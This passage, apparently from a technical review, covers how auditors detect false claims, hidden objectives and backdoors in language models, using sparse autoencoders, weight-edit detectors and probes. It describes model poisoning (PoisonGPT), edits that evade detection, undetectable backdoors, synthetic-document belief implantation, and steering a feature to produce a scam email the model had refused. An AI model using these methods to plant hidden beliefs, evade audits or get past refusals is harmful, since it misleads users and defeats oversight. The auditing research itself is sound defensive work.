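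Nobody can read 34 million labels, so the researchers searched mainly with prompts. An auditor looking for the tenfold painkiller dose could likewise run a sentence about the overdose through the model, list the features most active on the key word, and read their labels. Many of these features will concern grammar or punctuation. To remove them, the auditor can use several prompts on the subject, keep only the features active on every prompt, and discard any also active on unrelated text. The auditor can also look at features with similar directions, or rank features by their estimated effect on the model's answer.

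With these methods, Templeton and colleagues found features for biological weapons, illegal drug production, deception and scam emails. When they set the scam-email feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. They warn against concluding much from the existence of such features, since varied training text certainly covers all these subjects. An auditor who found no feature for biological weapons in a model trained on such text should therefore suspect that the dictionary or the search missed it before concluding that the model lacks this knowledge.

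### Counting boroughs

The boroughs are a useful test because the model demonstrably knew them and could name tens of streets in many of them. To check whether a concept had a feature, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept.

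London has 32 boroughs, so 60% coverage is about 19 of them. That figure has no sampling error for the boroughs themselves, but an auditor wants to know about coverage of other concepts. If the boroughs were a random sample of comparable concepts, the 95% confidence interval for the dictionary's coverage would be roughly 42% to 75%. The boroughs are not a random sample, however, and drug doses may not be comparable to them, so the real uncertainty is greater.

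Even so, the figure can be used to estimate how much a gap of this size weakens a clean result. With 60% coverage and a tool that never misses a claim it examines, the auditors who put the chance of a stored tenfold dose at 10% before their search would lower it to 4.3% after a clean result. With coverage at the low and high ends of the interval, the chance would be 6.1% and 2.7%. Better sensitivity could not lower these figures, because the remaining doubt comes entirely from concepts the search never examined.

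The 60% also depends on the search procedure. A borough counted as missing if its feature was only the sixth most active or had a vague label. But the raters were fairly generous. For Richard Feynman, they would have just barely accepted a description such as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman". If this procedure had found nothing for a suspect concept, it would have shown only that none of the five most active features on the chosen prompts had a matching label. It could not have shown that the model lacked the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can refer to something by combining broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

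### Why rare concepts go missing

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

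The relation between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a feature was similar in all four categories. The chance was even when the frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that weren't dead.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | A concept has an even chance of a feature if it appears slightly less than once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 million tokens |
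| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The chance that a dictionary has a feature for a concept rises with the concept's frequency, following an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic frequency scale. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. This pattern implies that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The training data would have to grow in proportion if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it.

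The dictionary may have missed some London boroughs because the loss function averages over all the training text, so a feature that corrects an error on one token in a billion barely changes the loss. Training reduces the loss far more by using the same feature for something common.

This is a problem for auditors because dangerous errors and instructions can be rare in training data. Suppose a training set of a trillion tokens included a hundred copies of a web page that mentions the wrong dose once. The dose would then appear once in 10 billion tokens, and under the rule, the dictionary would need about 800 times as many live features as the largest one for Sonnet. If thousands of pages repeated the error, ordinary testing would probably catch it without a dictionary. Hazardous instructions are often rare too, because few people can write them. The weapons features that Templeton and colleagues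 list have labels such as "Engineering or modifying viruses to increase their transmissibility or virulence", which describe subjects that newspapers discuss. A single quantity or laboratory step within such a subject appears much less often.

Auditors may be able to work around the frequency rule, though. The SAE's training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's text or in Sonnet's mattered. If the SAE's text matters, auditors can make medical concepts more frequent by training the SAE on more medical writing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives this some support, reporting that specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts. This approach requires auditors to know which subjects to oversample.

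### A feature is not yet a claim

Even if the dictionary has features for the painkiller and for doses in milligrams, an auditor cannot tell from their labels which dose the model would give. The auditor would need a feature for the drug together with the wrong dose. That combination is rarer than either of its parts, so the dictionary is less likely to contain it.

Auditors can come closer to supporting a claim by testing which features the model uses to reach an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completed with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.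 When the prompt was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

This is good evidence of the route from question to answer, but the researchers needed the question, the answer and a wrong alternative before they could start. An auditor who already has a question about a painkiller and a suspect dose can simply ask the model. Reading off the most active features would not have worked, because the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the sentence and the California feature the 97th. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked and say that some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

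The smallest dictionary has something like a falsehood feature for computer code. It is active on misspelt variable names, division by zero and false assertions such as 1 == 2. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there. But this feature responds to errors that the model recognises, so a feature of this kind would be no better than a truth probe at detecting a wrong dose that the model treats as correct.

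### What an inactive feature can hide

The dictionaries for Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The rest, up to 35%, is reconstruction error, which a search of the features does not cover. Reducing this error would not necessarily solve the auditor's problem, because a rare claim contributes very little to the total variance. A dictionary could explain 99% of the variance and still omit the claim.

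Features also split as dictionaries grow. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary had eleven, which were more specific. An auditor who monitored only one of the eleven would miss text that activated only the others.

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose a text about paracetamol should activate a "painkiller" feature and a "paracetamol" feature, each with strength 1 and with directions of length 1 at right angles. Together they add 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can rebuild the same vector while adding only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "paracetamol" feature that also carries the meaning "painkiller". The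 general "painkiller" feature still activates for other drugs, so its label looks right, but an auditor who relied on it to find every painkiller in the records would miss paracetamol. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent.

A second dictionary might also give a different result. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue that separate training runs on the same data are likely to produce different features and to describe the same activation differently. A dictionary has far more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, so several sparse combinations can rebuild a vector about equally well. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can be equally accurate and still activate different features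 on some inputs. Earlier studies they cite disagree about how much dictionaries vary between runs, but found that activations vary considerably. They propose a more stable sparse autoencoder and regard consistency between runs as a bare minimum for high-stakes uses, but a consistent method could still omit the same concept every time.

Auditors can make some use of this instability by training several dictionaries from different random starting points, called seeds, and searching them all. This should help most with concepts near the frequency threshold, where chance may decide whether a feature appears. A much rarer concept will probably be missing from every dictionary, just as programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

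### Bigger and better dictionaries

The dictionary may have missed boroughs because it was too small. Dictionaries covered more concepts as they grew: those with 4 million and 34 million features had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the 1-million one. But going from 1 million features to 34 million raised the number of live ones only about elevenfold. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had, which they called untenable without more efficient methods. The abstract of a version dated May 2026 still lists the incomplete set of features as a significant limitation.

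Researchers have since developed many new ways to train SAEs, and Lamsiyah and colleagues assess how well these recover the true features. The clearest figures come from synthetic tests, in which researchers generate artificial activations from a known dictionary and check how many of its features an SAE finds. One test used 128 true features. A common SAE design, which keeps a fixed number of features active per input, recovered 98.4% of them when that number was 20, but 23.4% when it was 50. A newer method recovered all of them when its settings covered the frequencies at which the true features occurred, but 3.9% when the settings were wrong.

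Recovery can thus be nearly complete if the designers' assumptions match the data. For a real language model, nobody has the true dictionary to check against. Low reconstruction error can't replace that check, since the survey treats reconstruction and recovery as separate questions. According to the survey, a search may fail because the concept isn't represented as a single direction, the SAE allows too few or too many active features, the training text contains too few examples, or the encoder didn't activate a feature that exists. An auditor has to rule out these explanations before treating a failed search as evidence about the model.

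### Probes for named concepts

Auditors who know what they are looking for can avoid the dictionary. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe trained on the original activations. They note that SAE features had looked better than ordinary probes in some classification studies, but that part of this advantage disappeared in comparisons with a stronger type of probe. In a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B into a chosen language, directions taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE-based ones scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers.

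Templeton and colleagues got the opposite result in a small comparison. They chose seven cases because steering with a feature had worked, and a direction calculated from a handful of example texts worked equally well in only two. They acknowledge that this simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

For a list of known drug doses, a probe is probably the better tool, provided the auditors have enough labelled examples to train it. A probe reads the activations directly, so a feature missing from the dictionary does not matter. According to the survey, the case for SAEs is stronger when researchers want to discover things they had not thought to look for. But gaps in the dictionary are also hardest to detect in that situation, because the auditors have no list to check it against, as they would with the London boroughs.

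### Reference atlases

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) propose a way to measure and search part of the gap. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features jointly on a reference panel of four models and interpret it once. To audit a new model, they run the same text through it and the panel, keep the shared features fixed, and fit only a decoder that rebuilds the new model's activations from those features. They then train a second SAE on what the decoder fails to rebuild. This gives the auditor the size of the unexplained remainder and a list of features found in it.

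The atlases left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained for models in the panels. For two models held out of training, they left 59% unexplained for a Mistral model and 73% for a Qwen model. In Qwen's unexplained variance, Wu and Che found a group of features related to emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments against individual rights. Steering along these features changed how the model framed political questions but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated control prompts. Wu and Che present this as a difference from the panel under the prompts they used, and make no broader claim about Qwen.

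They also tested the method on known positives by making small weight changes that gave each held-out model a hidden objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or advocating Ptolemy's epicycles. In all six runs (three seeds for each of the two models), the second SAE's top-ranked feature corresponded to the planted objective. On Mistral, they compared the method with a standard SAE and a method that contrasts two models, and neither achieved this. Six hits out of six are encouraging, but by the zero-failure bound they are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 61%, or lower if runs on the same model tend to succeed together.

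The second SAE's dictionary also has a limited number of features, so it can miss a rare claim too. The method also depends on the new model differing from the panel. If all five models had learned the wrong painkiller dose from copies of the same web page, the shared features might well rebuild it, and the remainder would show no sign of the error.

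## Searching weights for single rewritten facts

Some false claims enter a model after training, when someone edits its weights to change its answer about one fact. Auditors can search the weights for traces of such an edit without first finding a prompt that activates the claim.

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe an early demonstration by their company, Mithril Security, which edited the open model GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The edited and original models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. In a press report kept in the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the altered model "essentially the same as the original model, modulo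 the moon landing fact". Basheer (2023) covered the episode that July in an article also titled *PoisonGPT*.

ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel, so the small difference shows only that the edit barely changed how the model handles toxic language. One question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester would have had to think to ask it.

### How an edit changes one fact

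Huynh and Hardouin used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME treats an MLP as a store of keys and values. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the MLP's first matrix computes a key for the subject, and the second retrieves the value for that key. The report adds that inserting a behaviour by editing generally takes orders of magnitude fewer examples than conventional fine-tuning.

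ROME changes only the second matrix, *W*, in one middle layer. If the subject's key is a row of numbers *k*, the original value is *kW*. The editor works out which value would make the model give the new answer and calls the difference between the new and old values *r*. The edited matrix is then

*W′ = W + a r*

where *a* is a column of numbers and *r* is a row. The added part has rank one, which means that each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, *r*. ROME chooses *a* so that *k* times *a* equals 1, and the subject's value becomes exactly *kW + r*. For another subject with key *q*, the value shifts by *q* times *a* times *r*. The method keeps *q* times *a* small for typical keys, which it estimates from Wikipedia text. If the product is 0.02, the other subject's value moves by only 2% of *r*, usually too little to change an answer.

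In GPT-J, *W* has 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns. One edit can change all 67 million entries, yet 20,480 numbers are enough to describe the edit, and auditors can search for this regularity.

### Naming the new object

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much an auditor can learn from the edited matrix without the original matrix, the editing prompt or a list of suspect facts. Its tool, EditScope, outputs the object of the edited fact. If an edit changes the headquarters of the Hellenic Army from Athens to Glasgow, EditScope should output "Glasgow".

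To train it, the researchers used 600 matrices, each from a separate ROME edit that changed one fact. The facts covered 20 relations, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. The researchers put one matrix into the model and gave the model five invented tokens as input. They then adjusted the other weights in one layer to make the edited object a more likely output, and repeated this with the next matrix. The five tokens never change, so only the matrix carries information about which object is right.

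On 300 further edits from the same relations, EditScope named the object in 91.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.4% for GPT-2 XL, with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B in between. On 330 edits from 11 relations it had not trained on, its accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 99.7%. With r-ROME, a revised version of the editing method, the lowest figures for the two sets were 88.5% and 85.5%. Youssef and colleagues attribute the accuracy mainly to overfitting, meaning that an edit makes the new object far more probable than it needs to be. Some of the accuracy on new relations may also come from words that appeared in training, because different relations can share an object. London, for example, appears in their edits as a place of death, a company's headquarters and the city where a band started.

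An auditor who recovers only the object of a rewritten fact, such as "Glasgow", still has to find out what the model now places there. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the relation. Choosing among 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3, where guessing would give about 4%.

A bigger problem for an audit is that every matrix in EditScope's training and test sets contained an edit. The tool would still output a word for an unedited matrix, and Youssef and colleagues do not report how to recognise when this happens. Its accuracy of up to 99% therefore measures how often it correctly identifies an existing edit, not how often it detects that a matrix has been edited (its sensitivity). An audit would need another test to establish whether an edit is present, because EditScope cannot return a negative result on its own.

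### Telling edited weights from untouched ones

Youssef and colleagues propose such a test, based on singular value decomposition. This splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

*W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + σ₃u₃v₃ + …*

The singular values *σ* give the sizes of the pieces. Since a ROME edit adds a strong rank-one piece to the matrix, the edit should appear near the start of the sum. The similarity between the largest piece and the direction of the edit was 0.98 out of 1 in GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and none had an average similarity above 0.37.

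For the test, the researchers make 16 versions of the matrix by removing between 0 and 15 of its largest pieces. With each version in place, the model continues 100 passages of Wikipedia text by five tokens. The researchers then count the different continuations of each passage. Removing pieces should disturb an edited matrix more, because its largest pieces contain traces of the edit. In GPT-J, the average was 1.37 different continuations per passage for untouched weights and 2.46 for edited ones. In Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

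The paper sets no threshold for calling a matrix edited, so it can't report a miss rate or a false alarm rate. These would depend on how much individual matrices' scores vary around the averages. Suppose Llama 3's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both edited and untouched matrices. A threshold of 1.6, halfway between the averages, would then miss 21% of edits and flag 21% of untouched matrices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, both error rates would be below 1%. If the auditors don't know which layer to check, they have to test more matrices, which makes a false alarm more likely. At a false alarm rate of 5% per matrix, independent tests of 32 untouched layers would produce at least one false alarm 81% of the time.

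A simpler test compares the rows of a matrix with each other. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit pushes more than 80% of the rows in the same direction, making them more alike. For every relation tested, the edit raised average row similarity to at least 60 times its original value in GPT-2 XL and at least eight times in GPT-J. In Llama 3, about half the rows move one way and half the other, and their similarity hardly changes. An auditor who validated this test on GPT-J and then used it on Llama 3 would get a clean result whether or not the model contained an edit.

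### Starting from a list of suspect facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, presents a detector that does come with error rates. The detector needs a list of facts to check. For each fact, the auditor prompts the model and records the last layer's activations and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. A classifier trained on 126 examples then labels the fact as edited or unedited.

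The results depended heavily on the editing method. On GPT-J, the detector caught 97.4% of ROME edits to one set of facts, and 98.6% of its alarms were correct. On GPT-2 XL, it caught only 52.2% of edits to another set of facts made with MEND, which uses a second network to calculate the weight changes. Only 55.1% of its alarms were correct in that test, so it did little better than chance.

Even the good result would not let auditors check everything a model knows. If half the test facts were edited, as the scores of a control classifier suggest, the ROME detector raised a false alarm on about 1.4% of unedited facts. Applied to a million facts of which one is edited, it would wrongly flag about 14,000. The paper also assumes that the auditor knows the editing method, and it leaves the question of whether a model contains any edits to future work. The later tests on weights address that question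 and would not require a list of facts to check.

### What a clean result would establish

At best, a clean result from tests on the weights is strong evidence against a single edit of a known type at a known place. The row test comes closest to providing such evidence for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. The evidence would be weaker for Llama 3, because the row test fails on that model and nobody has measured the error rates of the singular-value test.

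Such a result would provide little evidence about the painkiller dose. A model has no added rank-one piece in its weights if it learned the dose from a bad web page or if developers implanted the belief through further training. A developer could cite the result in a safety case to argue that nobody tampered with a finished model in this way.

The appendices to Youssef and colleagues' paper help to show how much depends on knowing the editing method. The researchers tried EditScope on three other editing methods, MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT can edit many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that the model's other facts don't use.

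| Editing method | Model | Object named correctly, familiar relations | Object named correctly, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope almost always fails on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting, so the new object does not stand out in the weights. They undid AlphaEdit edits most often when they removed 475 pieces from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. A test that removes at most 15 would probably detect little.

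A clean result from a method with such a blind spot can be misleading. Suppose auditors think there is a 5% chance that the model contains a ROME edit and a 5% chance that it contains an AlphaEdit edit, and their detector catches 95% of ROME edits and 2% of AlphaEdit edits. A clean result lowers the chance of an edit from 10% to 5.4%, and nearly all of the remaining chance is of an AlphaEdit edit.

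One detector might still cover several methods. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that switches off selected weights. It reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones. Different edits therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, which auditors could examine first.

EditScope also needs the edited matrix and its position in the model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit each changed five matrices, and MEND changed six. Youssef and colleagues knew which ones, and the rest of the model was unedited. An outside auditor may not know which matrices were edited, and other weights will also have changed if the developer has trained the model further since the edit. An auditor who can reach the model only through a chat service cannot run these tests.

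The third assumption is that the edit is isolated. In the main experiments, each edited model contained one changed fact. The appendices also cover 1,000 edits, made at once or in ten batches of 100, but there the researchers tested only whether they could reverse the edits. For MEMIT on Qwen, the best reversal rate fell from 55% for single edits to 47% for 1,000 at once, and the number of pieces they had to remove rose from 33 to 1,065. For AlphaEdit, the rate hardly changed. The researchers did not test whether EditScope could name any of the 1,000 objects, or whether the singular-value test would still separate edited from untouched weights. A model in which a developer has legitimately updated hundreds of facts would be in this untested condition.

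### Comparing the model with an earlier copy

The search is easier if the auditors also have the original matrix, because they can subtract it from the new one. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that the rank of the difference generally gives the number of edited facts. To find the subjects, they compute a key for each name on a candidate list and check how well it fits the difference. In batches of 10 to 100 edits, they recovered between 93% and 100% of the subjects on average. The method worked for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so a reference copy lets auditors recover much of what EditScope misses.

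Sun and colleagues assume that the candidate list includes the edited subjects and that the two copies differ only by the edits. A developer checking its own release usually has earlier copies, but it has probably fine-tuned the model in between. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that harmless fine-tuning can also produce a change concentrated in a few rank-one pieces. Its check for such changes flagged only one of two altered matrices in Microsoft's Phi-2 model, while a check for unusual rows flagged both. By contrast, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) reports that comparing the signals inside a network with those of a clean reference copy reliably separated planted changes from ordinary fine-tuning across eight attacks and four datasets. Those attacks planted hidden triggers, so the result may not apply to edits of single facts.

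An editor who expects a comparison can also disguise the edit. Sun and colleagues mixed the keys of unrelated subjects into the update to protect private information that a developer has edited out. With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, this moved the true subjects' average rank on the candidate list from 51, almost perfect for 100 subjects, to 394. The edits still worked 96% of the time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

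*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

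Their first theorem concerns auditors who can only query the model. The company adds a check for a valid digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without the key. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an auditor without the key cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered model behaves differently. The proof does not show that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights.

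The second theorem covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a small network with one hidden layer:

*output = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))*

An honest trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and trains only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer instead draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to an input *x* then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the output. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would be at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to protect data even from quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient test, including any future interpretability tool, can detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and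 colleagues sketch a similar result for another one-layer network, based on a different hardness assumption.

This rules out a general guarantee that inspecting a model from an untrusted trainer will reveal every backdoor, but it does not show that ordinary stored falsehoods are undetectable. The construction depends on a trainer who deliberately tampers with the random numbers and keeps a key, and nobody does this when a model learns a wrong dose from a web page. The backdoor also has to stay inactive on practically all normal inputs. If a wrong dose appears when a parent asks an ordinary question, an auditor with the drug label can easily detect it by asking the same question. Even a deliberate ROME edit lacks this protection, since it changes the answer to a recognisable question and can leave measurable traces in the weights.

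Large language models are also very different from the network in the second theorem. Their developers train all the layers, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive such training.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers cannot cryptographically protect a backdoor if they can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the training process must learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. But the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples, and auditors whose search has found nothing have no such examples. It also does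 not cover attackers who write a trigger directly into the weights, as other researchers have done.

When inspection is inconclusive, a buyer can ask for proof of how the trainer made the model. Huynh and Hardouin recommend cryptographic proof that ties a model to its training data and code, and they used PoisonGPT to promote a tool their company was building to provide it. Such a proof would have exposed their edited copy of GPT-J. To catch the dishonest trainer in the second theorem, who uses exactly the promised data and code, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers the trainer used.

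## False beliefs taught through synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) teaches a model a false belief more thoroughly than a single-fact edit, which changes one association in the model's weights. Researchers generate thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then train a finished model on them. For an auditor, this is a controlled version of a model learning a falsehood from a bad web page. Because the researchers know which falsehood the model has learned, they can check whether a tool detects it.

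Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how firmly models hold beliefs taught through synthetic documents. One false claim they taught the models is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C).

### Teaching a model to bake cakes at 450°F

The researchers start with what they call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The procedure then has four steps:

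1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long, then criticises and revises each one.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model on the mixture to predict each token from the ones before it, as in its original training.

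Training reduces the usual loss for predicting text:

*loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)*

Training lowers this loss by making "450" more probable after words like "preheat the oven to", whether or not 450 is correct. The loss excludes the tag, so the model learns to bring up cake temperatures after seeing the tag but not to produce the tag itself. Models trained without the tag and the web pages tended to mention their new belief in unrelated conversations.

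The researchers trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank update, here of rank 64. A rank-one update also worked if the model went through the documents ten times instead of once. A belief taught this way could therefore leave a rank-one change in the weights, much as a single-fact edit does, but a trainer who adjusts all the weights need not leave one.

Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim. The false belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly, but the apparent credibility of the people and institutions they cited made little difference. In one test, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened only the most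 absurd beliefs, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. A developer who screens medical text should probably delete pages with wrong doses, because a warning label may not stop the model from learning the doses.

### Which beliefs survived

Slocum and colleagues taught 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

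| Class | Description | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Technical, and wrong only on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before cutoff | A conceivable but false recent event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After cutoff | An event too recent for the training data to contradict | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

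The researchers counted the cake claim as egregious. They set tasks that never mentioned the claim, to see whether the models used their beliefs or only repeated them. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. SDF models consistently used the false claim, though some egregious claims had less effect. AlphaEdit, the editing method that had defeated EditScope, did poorly on all three kinds of task.

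The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. This somewhat eases the worry that an English-language audit would miss what a model stores in another language, at least for beliefs that appeared in many different documents.

The researchers then challenged the beliefs. They told the models that someone had just finetuned them on something false and that they should answer from first principles. They asked the models to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most SDF beliefs survived all three challenges, apart from some egregiously false ones, and some models tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the universe context. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often gave it up.

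More reasoning did not help either. In tests on six of the claims, varying the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens had no consistent effect, and the model changed sides in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model to find its own errors by checking its work.

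Some beliefs appeared in one kind of test but not in another. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who used only the second kind of question would not have detected the false belief.

Whether a false belief took hold depended largely on how plausible the claim was to the model before training. The probability the model initially gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the researchers' measures. The most plausible falsehoods were the easiest to teach and the hardest to detect with a probe.

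### What the truth probes reported

A linear truth probe multiplies an activation vector *x* by a set of learned weights *w* and adds a constant:

*score = w · x + b*

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 true and false statements that put real things into categories, for example by classing a Colombian airline as a company. A positive score from the probe means "true". They recorded the activations at the last token in layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model and confirmed that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements.

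The researchers then tested the probe on the implanted claims, using 40 multiple-choice questions about each. Every question had one option that matched the false claim and one that matched the fact it replaced. They completed the question with each option and ran the probe on both versions. They counted the probe as fully inverted when it classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

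The probe was often inverted for all but the most egregious claims. This was also true for models that had only read the claim in their instructions, even though those models often abandoned it under pressure. A reading of "true" therefore doesn't show that a belief is lasting. With ordinary chat answers in place of multiple-choice questions, the probe was less reliable and often misclassified statements even in the original model.

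#### A probe trained to catch the implants

A falsehood could resemble a truth on a general-purpose probe and still differ from it in some other way. To look for such a difference, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Together with 20 facts they had not implanted, this gave 60 subjects, each with its own questions. They trained a probe on 59 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the sixtieth, repeating this for every subject.

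The true implants served as a control. Without them, the probe could have succeeded by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

The probe detected the egregious and subtle falsehoods but missed all of those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. The paper doesn't give the total number of misses, but its 24 claims include nine egregious and five subtle ones, which leaves ten about recent events, apparently five from before the cutoff and five from after. If all five after-cutoff claims were among the 20 implanted, the probe missed eight of the 20, a sensitivity of 60%.

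The probe's sensitivity differed greatly between the classes. On the same assumption, it caught all ten less plausible falsehoods but only two of the ten plausible ones. If auditors start from a 10% chance that the model stores a particular false claim, a clean result would lower that chance to 4.3% at the average sensitivity, but only to 8.2% at the 20% sensitivity for plausible claims.

It isn't clear which figure applies to the painkiller dose. A tenfold error about a common drug conflicts with much else the model has read, so it may resemble the subtle class. For a rarely mentioned drug, the model may have read nothing that contradicts the error, as with false claims about events after the cutoff.

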